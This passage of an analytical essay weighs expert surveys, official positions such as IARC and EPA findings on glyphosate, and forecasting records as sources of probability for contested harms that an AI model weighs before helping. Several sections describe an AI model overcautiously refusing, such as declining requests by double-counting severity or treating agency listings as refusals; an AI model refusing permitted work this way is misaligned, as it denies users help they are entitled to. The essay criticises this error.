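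4. She computes an information score, which is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a small part of the possible range. For each question it is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the range that a band covers, and she averages this over the questions.
5. She multiplies the two scores, sets the product to zero for any expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and scales the products so that they add up to 1.
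6. These are the weights in a linear pool of the experts' distributions for the real question.

Most applications of the model concern quantities rather than yes/no claims. For example, for *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), a facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, and the experts then estimated future changes. Estimating quantities suits a contested harm reasonably well, because the claim has to specify the size of the effect anyway. A panel could estimate how many extra cases of depression heavy app use causes per 1,000 teenagers. If only an effect above 20 extra cases would matter, p is the share of the pooled distribution above 20.

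Here is an invented panel of three, with ten seeds to keep the counts simple:

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight | Probability of more than 20 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.2 | below 0.01 | 0.90 |

Expert C gives narrow ranges that miss the truth six times out of ten, so C's estimates get almost no weight. The pooled probability is 0.24 with these weights, but would be 0.55 if all three experts counted equally. At a break-even credence of 0.3, whether the assistant helps would depend on how the experts did on the seed questions.

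Ten questions are a small basis for weighting experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges and differed only in four median estimates. One of them happened to get those four answers exactly right, and because of how the bands count exact matches, her calibration score was 0.39 instead of 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated and advise against reading much into such gaps. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so her four exact answers would roughly halve her influence.

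Seeds that share a cause create a larger problem. If most of the seeds are mental-health figures from 2020, an expert who didn't foresee the pandemic will miss many of them for that one reason, and the formula will count each miss as a separate mistake. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that a test that should reject 5% of them could reject up to 68%. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they depend on assumptions about how the seeds are related. Adding more seeds helps only if they are different enough, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) identifies the expert time each one takes as a major drawback.

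The model also assumes that people who do well on the seeds will do well on the real question. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that some early comparisons favouring the model couldn't test this, because they used Cooke's own formula to score the weights on the same seeds used to set them.

A survey can reward experts for careful answers even when nobody knows the correct ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the Bayesian truth serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts what her colleagues will answer. Experts earn more for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that proves more common than the panel predicted. For example, if 30% of a panel say the harm is real and the average prediction was 15%, those who said so get a bonus. A rational expert treats her own view as some evidence of what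 others think, so she expects her colleagues to underestimate how many people share it. She therefore has the best chance of the bonus if she reports what she believes, as long as the others are honest too. The method rewards honesty but doesn't ensure that the panel is right.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Even a perfect survey measures only what specialists believe. *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003) treats shared knowledge as one possible explanation for their agreement, among others such as shared bias.

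Agreement among specialists, like an agency's finding, is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true. It is stronger evidence when the specialists reached their views independently. Suppose you assign a probability of 0.2 to a proposed mechanism of harm, and each of three specialists is twice as likely to accept it if it is real as if it is not. Their agreement raises your probability to 0.67 if they worked from separate data, but only to 0.33 if two of them just followed the third.

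In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller proposes three conditions for a knowledge-based consensus, each of which a field can meet to varying degrees. Social calibration requires everyone to mean the same thing by the claim and use the same standards of evidence. Apparent consilience requires varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way, with no contrary evidence ignored. Social diversity requires the people who agree to differ in background, interests and funding. Miller doesn't require full independence, because researchers who criticise and build on one another's work often reach better conclusions than isolated ones.

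A large majority of experts can be wrong, as they were about stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, researchers agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, and a survey would have given the bacterial theory a very low probability. Miller traces the error to several separate influences: a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. These influences all favoured the acid theory, so averaging more opinions wouldn't have cancelled the error.

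Diversity among researchers matters even when their evidence looks varied. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Tobacco companies then turn out to have funded all the studies. A survey could record each respondent's funding and report the answers of those without industry funding separately. That would expose bought opinions, but it wouldn't help if honest researchers without such funding had formed their views by reading the funded studies.

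The historian of science Naomi Oreskes similarly ties the reliability of scientific consensus to a diverse community that is open to criticism.

Anonymous surveys can reveal disagreements that joint statements hide. In 1956, leading American geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses when they issued a consensus report on atomic radiation. According to Miller, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Separate, private answers would probably have revealed the disagreements.

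However, private answers can fail the condition of social calibration. The philosopher Steve Fuller calls agreement among people polled separately "accidental", because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way, and a new wording could change the result. One respondent may take "social media harms teenagers" to mean any harm to anyone, while another thinks of a rise in clinical depression. Members of a Delphi panel can discover such differences when they explain their reasons, and asking for an estimate of cases per 1,000 makes them less likely.

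Miller's test is for accepting a claim as known, and few contested harms would pass it because the lines of evidence usually conflict. An assistant that weights a harm by its probability can still use a pooled estimate of 0.37 from experts who disagree, and their disagreement helps show how far the estimate might move.

### Missing surveys and disputed experts

For many contested harms, nobody has run a survey. A developer could commission one and spread the cost over every request that depends on the same mechanism. That is feasible for teenage depression but not for the thousands of narrower disputes an assistant encounters. Panels of language models would be quicker, though they would need a track record of their own. Where a survey covers only the general claim, the assistant could treat the expert panel as what Elga calls a guru, adopting its probability after adjusting for information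 the panel lacked, but the result would again depend partly on the assistant's own judgement.

Deciding whom to ask is harder. Developmental psychologists, psychiatrists, epidemiologists, economists and media researchers all study social media and adolescents, and they disagree about which methods can establish causation. Suppose a survey reaches 200 psychologists, whose mean credence is 0.30, and 50 psychiatrists, whose mean is 0.60. Weighting every respondent equally gives 0.36, while weighting the two disciplines equally gives 0.45. At a break-even credence of 0.4, the assistant would help under the first scheme and decline under the second.

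Inviting only people who have published on the question may exclude researchers who think the effect is too trivial to study. Judging experts by their performance on seed questions is more attractive, but somebody must still write those questions. Questions about clinical diagnoses would favour psychiatrists, while questions about survey trends would favour epidemiologists. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seeds when a study spans several sub-disciplines, or separate panels if there is enough money, but they concede that little is known about how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields.

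Separate panels for each discipline at least keep the disagreement visible. If the developer can't tell which discipline has the right standards of evidence, the case resembles the one in which Tammet and colleagues find averaging correct. The developer would then weight each discipline's estimate by their own probability that it is the discipline to trust. A survey can't supply those weights, because its organisers would first have to decide which experts to ask.

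## The case for official institutional positions

The organisers of a survey have to choose which experts to ask, and critics can dispute their choice. An official body usually makes this choice under public rules set in advance. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, publishes rules on which experts it invites to judge a suspected carcinogen, what they may read and which words they may use for their verdict. An assistant that relies on such bodies starts from a finding its users can look up.

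### What official bodies offer

IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sets out the current procedure. About a year before a meeting, IARC names the agents it will review and calls for data and experts. Candidates declare their financial interests, research funding and relevant public statements, and IARC publishes a summary of those interests with the participants' names two months before the meeting. Experts with a serious conflict of interest can join the discussion but not the evaluation. The group then meets for about eight days, and someone unconnected with a study leads the discussion of it. A model that assesses the same studies in a few minutes has no comparable safeguards, and neither do most surveys.

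Regulators can also demand new evidence, while an AI model can use only the studies that exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which pesticides companies may sell in the United States. In 2010, it required manufacturers of glyphosate, a common weedkiller, to carry out additional health and ecological studies for its review, according to EPA's web page *Glyphosate*.

People who think an official body is wrong have ways to challenge it, including going to court, which they can't do over a model's own probability estimate. The EPA put its work on glyphosate and cancer before a panel of outside scientists in 2016. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the human-health part of the agency's interim decision on the chemical, after finding that the agency's evidence didn't support its conclusion about cancer. National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health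 Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) describes a milder check, in which the agency listed the studies it had found since 2017 and gave the public a month to point out any it had missed.

The last advantage is predictability. If a developer announces which agency its assistant follows on a subject, users can predict how the assistant will treat a request and notice when it departs from the policy. A model's own credence is harder to predict because it can depend on how the developer extracts it.

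IARC's openness has limits, as it never releases its working drafts. It aims for broad agreement, which need not be unanimous, and may summarise the minority's interpretation. But outsiders can't recompute the verdict with certain members excluded, as they could exclude respondents from a published survey. Official bodies also cover few of the disputes that an assistant meets, and they can be slow to correct themselves.

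### What an official position states

The assistant needs a probability to use an official position in the formula, but most positions don't contain one. Official positions also address different questions.

A hazard classification is a judgment about whether something can cause harm at all. IARC defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability of cancer at a given exposure. It classifies only hazards, placing agents in Group 1 (carcinogenic), Group 2A (probably carcinogenic), Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or Group 3 (not classifiable). IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance", so "probably" should not be read as a probability above 0.5.

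The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, using set criteria. Group 2A generally requires two of the following: limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA. At least one of the two must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues. A working group can apply these criteria without estimating how likely the agent is to cause cancer. Group 3 is not a finding of safety, and often means that important studies are missing.

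A quantitative risk assessment estimates how much harm a given exposure does, or whether the exposure is below a safe limit. This is more useful to an assistant because it helps estimate H, the size of the harm, as well as p. But assessors often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. When the EPA estimates how much pesticide people eat, it frequently assumes that farmers treat every acre of a crop and that residues are at the legal maximum. A finding of no concern under those assumptions is reassuring, but if the EPA does find a concern, its estimate of the harm is probably larger than the average harm that the formula needs.

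Ratings of the certainty of evidence show how much to trust an estimate. The World Health Organization and many medical guideline panels use GRADE, the best-known rating system. A panel rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small samples, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

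A harm can be probable even when the evidence for it is rated as low certainty. Suppose observational studies suggest that an app causes 20 extra cases of depression per 1,000 teenagers, and a panel rates this estimate as low certainty. The true figure could be 0 or 60. An assistant that translated "low" into a 10% probability that the app causes harm would be treating a lack of good evidence as evidence that the app is harmless.

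A precautionary rule governs what officials do while the evidence is incomplete. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. European Union law generally bars pesticide ingredients that regulators have classified as known or presumed human carcinogens, unless people's exposure is negligible. A ban under such a rule shows that legislators didn't want to take the risk, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely the harm is.

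The absence of a regulatory measure can also mislead. The New Lede's *Even when EPA finds a pesticide cancer risk, agency rarely requires warnings* reports an analysis by advocacy groups of labels for products whose ingredients the EPA considers probable or likely carcinogens. Only 69 of 4,919 labels carried a cancer warning from the agency. An assistant that took the label as the official position would miss the EPA's own classification for nearly 99% of these labels.

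### The IPCC's likelihood scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, does attach probabilities to many of its findings. Its guidance to authors defines seven main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
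| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An assistant can nearly read p off this table, though the ranges overlap. "Likely" covers both 0.67 and 0.97, but IPCC reports are supposed to use the more precise term when possible, so a plain "likely" suggests a probability between 0.66 and 0.90. That range is enough to decide a request with a break-even credence of 0.2, but not one with a break-even of 0.8. The IPCC also rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. "High confidence" is therefore closer to a GRADE rating than to a probability.

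Readers often misinterpret the IPCC's likelihood terms. In a 2009 study, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors intended. The estimates differed considerably from the IPCC's definitions, even among volunteers who had the definitions in front of them. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues published a repeat of the exercise with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. People consistently placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range next to the term, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought their answers closer to the definitions.

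For an assistant, this error matters most at the low end of the scale. "Very unlikely" means at most 0.10, but a reader who pulls it towards the middle might take it as 0.25. If the break-even probability is 0.2, that reader would decline a request that the IPCC's own probability supports granting. A language model has learned these words largely from people who use them loosely, so it could make the same mistake. The developer can address this with little effort by giving the model the table and having it give users the range along with the word.

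### Inductive risk

Most official bodies don't publish such a scale. They list a substance or leave it off, and the consequences of being wrong can affect how much evidence they require before listing it. Philosophers have argued about this problem, called inductive risk, since the 1950s.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

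Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. This division of labour is attractive for an assistant, which could take one probability from the scientists and compare it with the break-even credence of each request.

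Rudner anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.35 has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 0.35, and so has still decided that a hypothesis is well enough established. His objection isn't very convincing, because a person can have a credence of 0.35 without first accepting a further claim about that credence.

Heather Douglas gave a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Researchers make choices long before they have a probability to report, and those choices trade missed harms against false alarms. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver on different occasions counted different numbers of tumours. Someone who calls the borderline cases tumours is less likely to miss a real harm and more likely to raise a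 false alarm. Any probability calculated from the count therefore depends on how the borderline cases were classified.

Douglas's point means that a published probability involves value judgements, so Jeffrey's division of labour can't be complete, but it is still worth having. If the borderline slides move a probability from 0.25 to 0.35, a critic can recount them and see what difference they make. The critic can learn far less from a listing, because the body gives the same label to every probability above its threshold.

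### Counting precaution twice

The threshold follows from the costs. Suppose that missing a real harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and count the false alarm as 1. If the body's credence is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, since action is a mistake only if the harm isn't real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × 9. Acting is better when

9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1

If the consequences of wrongly listing or omitting a harm justify a 10% threshold, an institution should list a harm that it considers 85% likely to be imaginary. The listing therefore shows that the institution puts the probability above 10%, but not that it puts it as high as 90%.

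Suppose the body's credence is 0.15, but an assistant reads the listing as 0.9. A user makes a request with a benefit of 10 that adds 50 units of harm if the mechanism is real. The expected harm is 7.5 at the body's credence, so the assistant should help, but the assistant calculates 45 and declines. It has counted severity twice, because the body had already lowered its threshold for listing to account for severity, and the assistant then multiplied by severity again. With a benefit of 10, the misreading makes the assistant decline whenever the possible harm is above about 11 units, when the correct cut-off is about 67.

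To avoid this, the assistant could treat the listing as a decision and decline whatever the body has listed, without calculating expected harm. That works if missed harms and false alarms are as bad relative to each other for the assistant as they are for the body, but often they aren't. A missed harm may be far worse than a false alarm for an agency that licenses a pesticide, but when an assistant is asked to summarise a study of the same pesticide, refusing does some damage and answering does almost none.

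The other way is to estimate how often the body's listings are correct. Suppose an agency examines 100 suspected harms. Its credence is 0.05 for 60 of them, 0.2 for 30 and 0.8 for 10, and it is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.1, it lists 40 harms, of which 14 are real, so a listing supports a credence of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, it lists 10, of which 8 are real, so a listing supports a credence of 0.8. Raising the threshold also raises the credence for an unlisted harm, from 0.05 to 0.10. The assistant therefore needs to know the threshold, which official bodies seldom state as a number. It also needs to know which suspected harms the agency examines, because if the agency examines only strong suspects, more of its listings will be correct at any threshold.

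### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is the standard example of official bodies openly disagreeing. IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic in March 2015. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The EPA concluded in 2017 that it was not likely to be carcinogenic, and regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan, among others, take a similar view.

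| Body | Question | Evidence admitted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer in people at some exposure? | Public studies, including studies of the finished products | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| EFSA, 2015 | Does the active ingredient meet the EU's criteria for a carcinogen? | Public studies and manufacturers' unpublished ones | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard |
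| EPA, 2017 | Is glyphosate likely to cause cancer at the exposures people can expect? | Public studies and manufacturers' unpublished ones | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

The EPA attributes its disagreement with IARC partly to the difference between hazard and risk. Under the rules in force in 2015, IARC identified hazards even when the risk was very low at current exposures. The EPA's verdict applied only "at doses relevant to human health risk assessment", a condition that AgriBusiness Global's *EPA Determines Glyphosate Unlikely to Cause Cancer* quotes from the agency's paper. Glyphosate could therefore be a hazard in IARC's sense and still pass the EPA's test.

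But the bodies also disagreed about what the studies show. EFSA assessed the hazard, as IARC did, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The EPA considered a weaker label, "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential", and decided that the evidence as a whole didn't support even that.

IARC's working group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, mainly from studies that linked it to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. IARC defines "limited" to mean that a causal link is credible but that chance, bias or confounding could also explain the results. The group rated the animal evidence as sufficient, and found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress. EFSA and the EPA looked at many of the same human and animal studies and found them less persuasive.

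IARC and the regulators also drew on different studies. IARC generally admits only published or publicly available research, so that outsiders can check it. Regulators also use tests that manufacturers commission and submit. In a 2019 paper, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for plaintiffs against Monsanto, compared the tests for genetic damage that the EPA and IARC had tabulated. He found that 99% of the manufacturers' tests in the EPA's tables were negative, while 70% of the published tests in IARC's were positive. The EPA had also relied mostly on tests of pure glyphosate, whereas IARC gave a lot of weight to tests of finished weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. Either set of tests could mislead, because manufacturers have an interest in negative results and journals tend to prefer positive ones.

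Official labels for the same chemical can also change a great deal. National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) traces the EPA's changing labels for glyphosate. In 1985 an agency review called it a "possible human carcinogen". The agency's outside advisers thought the data were equivocal, and after one more animal study the EPA moved glyphosate to a category for evidence of non-carcinogenicity. The EPA has considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer since 1991.

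The matter is still open in 2026. After the 2022 court ruling, the EPA withdrew its interim decision, but it maintains that this doesn't mean its cancer finding is wrong. It is now updating its assessment, which in August it expected to finish in late 2026. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date.

In June the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto against John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) explains that the question was who decides what a pesticide label must contain. The justices held, seven to two, that federal law prevents states from requiring a warning that the EPA doesn't. Reason's *Supreme Court Quashes Scientifically Bogus Lawsuits Against Roundup Herbicide* (2026) treats the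 decision as a victory for science, but the justices didn't rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer, so the decision gave the EPA's position more legal force without adding evidence for it.

In November, scientists at another federal agency, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, contradicted the EPA in three papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* reports that the scientists found a positive association between glyphosate products and blood and lymph cancers, along with tumours in several animal studies. The scientists concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but added that the effects were generally small and that not every study found them. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, objected that the papers contain no new data and that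 the existing data don't support much of a link. Both agencies answer to politicians with strong views on the chemical. An assistant told to follow "the US government" on glyphosate would have to choose between the two agencies.

Suppose a landscaping firm asks an assistant for a spraying schedule for a crew that will use a glyphosate product several days a week for years. The assistant needs the probability that this much exposure causes enough extra lymphoma to matter, say at least one extra case per 1,000 workers. IARC's verdict is about whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, not how many cases it causes. The EPA's verdict covers workers who follow the label, but the agency doesn't give a probability that its verdict is wrong.

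To use invented numbers, a reasonable person could assign a probability of 0.6 to glyphosate products causing lymphoma at some exposure, 0.25 to the crew's exposure causing at least one extra case per 1,000, and 0.03 to a home gardener's exposure doing so. She could also accept that IARC and the EPA each gave a defensible answer to its own question. An assistant that turned IARC's "probably carcinogenic" into 0.6 and used it for the gardener would give a probability twenty times hers. One that turned the EPA's "not likely" into 0.03 and used it for the crew would give about an eighth of hers.

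A developer could keep much of the predictability of official positions by publishing its own conversion table, with a probability for each combination of official category, level of exposure and size of effect. Users could look up the figure for the landscaping crew and object to it. But the figure would be the developer's own estimate, so it would have only part of the authority that official positions get from IARC's procedures and from court review of the EPA.

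## Track records on questions with known answers

A developer who writes such a conversion table can't check it against the truth about glyphosate, because nobody has settled that yet. But the developer can look at how models, experts and official bodies did on questions that have since been answered, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates or how much the world warmed.

### Models and superforecasters on ForecastBench

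The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge forecasts, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. A program writes half of them from data series such as share prices, and FRI takes the other half from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. FRI computes Brier scores and adjusts them for question difficulty.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best of them, built by Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed about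 14% of the time, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest gap. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute cautions that many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, with 39 superforecasters. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of FRI's published data, Dominus (2026) counted only 57 market questions from that round that have resolved. AI systems have since answered thousands of other questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on adjusting for question difficulty. FRI expects that adjustment to become less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but has published no results from it so far.

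Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but its complaints about the design are specific. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that they had little time to answer a large number of questions, and that about eight people answered each question, when the company would normally use at least 16.

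A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the opposite objection, pointing out that FRI compares a single model with the median of a human crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one member. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. Its result is best read as matching the median of a small group of hurried superforecasters, which is still a high standard.

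The published scores are easy to misread. FRI reports a Brier Index, calculated as (1 − √Brier) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In August, they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6. Dominus found that the superforecasters' forecasts and margin over the market hadn't changed. Their index fell because FRI ties the scale to the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen. Without the rescaling, the superforecasters' squared error stayed about 0.017 below the market's, while the best AI system's went from about 0.002 above the market's to 0.022 below it, a larger improvement than the index suggests.

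### The price in the prompt

On market questions, FRI gives entrants the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly, according to FRI figures that Good Judgment quotes. Market prices are fairly accurate, so a model that copies them scores well without doing any forecasting.

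Dominus therefore compared 527 entrants with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is weak for Cassi's system, because FRI had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

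The test was also slightly harder than it sounds, because its benchmark was the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price entrants saw in the prompt. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying that older price would have. The other 69 did better, but Dominus didn't test which of those leads were more than luck.

Entrants saw the market prices, so their scores on market questions reflect the accuracy of those prices as well as their own skill. This doesn't make the contest unfair, because the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. But an assistant estimating a contested harm will rarely have a market price to start from.

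In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market trackers. The company adds that its superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a probability of 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and that the cut happened. One success is little evidence that 100% was the better forecast. Compared with 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't, so it has the better expected score only when the true probability is above 96%.

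### Fresh contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In early 2026, it compared ten of its professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions. It picked the bots by their results on other questions and didn't let them see the humans' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question. They could also read one another's forecasts and comments, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork.

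The score for each yes/no question was 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the true outcome. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which corresponds to the humans giving the true outcome a probability about 1% higher in relative terms, such as 0.506 instead of 0.50. In the second quarter of 2025 the average had been −20.03, which corresponds to the humans giving a probability about 22% higher.

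In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported an average of −0.26 for the following season, again too close to zero to show a winner. Nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

Bots have also won an open contest, the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that they came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. But together with the two contests against professionals, its results are good evidence that the best AI systems are now close to the best people on questions with that time frame.

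### Pipelines and plain assistants

Nearly all of these results come from specialised pipelines. Cassi's pipeline breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters what it finds, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about teenage depression in an ordinary chat gets nothing like this unless the developer has built it in.

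Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on a sample of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving them only the wording of each question. For comparison, they scored a forecaster that gives every question the same probability, the overall share that resolved yes. The first row of the table shows their results for questions that resolved after June 2025.

| Model | What it had | Result | Comparison |
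|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | The question | Brier score of 0.183–0.192 | 0.216 for giving the overall rate every time |
| FRI's own baseline models | Market question without the price | Brier Index of 51.5 | 50 for always answering 50% |
| FRI's own baseline models | Market question with the price | Brier Index of 68.1 | 70.9 for copying the price |
| GPT-5.1 with a standard prompt | Search results and five runs combined | 18th of 173 bots on Metaculus | 2nd of 96 for the best such bot a year earlier |

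The Claude models' error was only 11–15% lower than that of the constant forecast. Three of the four may have had an advantage, since their training data ran past June 2025 and could have included some of the outcomes. The fourth, Opus 4.1, did not have this advantage but scored best. Scores varied more by topic than by Claude model. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports.

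Dominus calculated that FRI's baseline models, when given the price, did worse than they would have done by repeating it. This is a problem for the total-evidence argument, which assumes that a model can take in someone else's number and improve on it.

The models in the table are no longer the newest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) puts general models only about six months behind specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year. But on Metaculus, the best models with a standard prompt have fallen further behind the leading pipelines, even though overall accuracy has risen. Metaculus also found that a longer reasoning setting raised GPT-5.1's score from 4.56 to 11.32, on a scale where the average entrant scores 0. A developer therefore can't cite Cassi's record to support a chatbot that answers from memory in a few seconds, and would have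 to test the product as users get it.

### Experts, alone and in panels

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates of future events from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying much the same. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than experts from other fields were. Simple statistical rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than either group.

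Many of the experts were badly overconfident. Events they considered impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they considered certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. An assistant should therefore have treated a probability of 0 from these experts as about 0.15.

Tetlock mostly scored individuals, and averaging their forecasts would have removed some of their overconfidence. He also found that experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Experts the media often quoted tended to do worse, so a developer choosing a panel shouldn't simply pick the most famous names.

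Panels that follow Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions, have a better record. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested the weights in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They took 33 panels from studies since 2006, set the weights using some of each panel's seed questions, and scored the pooled estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. Individually, about 70% of some 320 experts failed a calibration test that only 5% of perfectly calibrated experts would fail.

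In 2021, Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi extended the data to 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 65% compared with averaging the experts' best guesses. With equal weights, the median improved them by 46%, so most of the benefit came from asking experts for full distributions and pooling those. That is useful for a developer who can't write good seed questions. Cooke had an interest in the outcome because he invented the method, but he and his colleagues tested it fairly. Their test can't show how well the weights work on a panel's real question, because the held-out questions were also seed questions.

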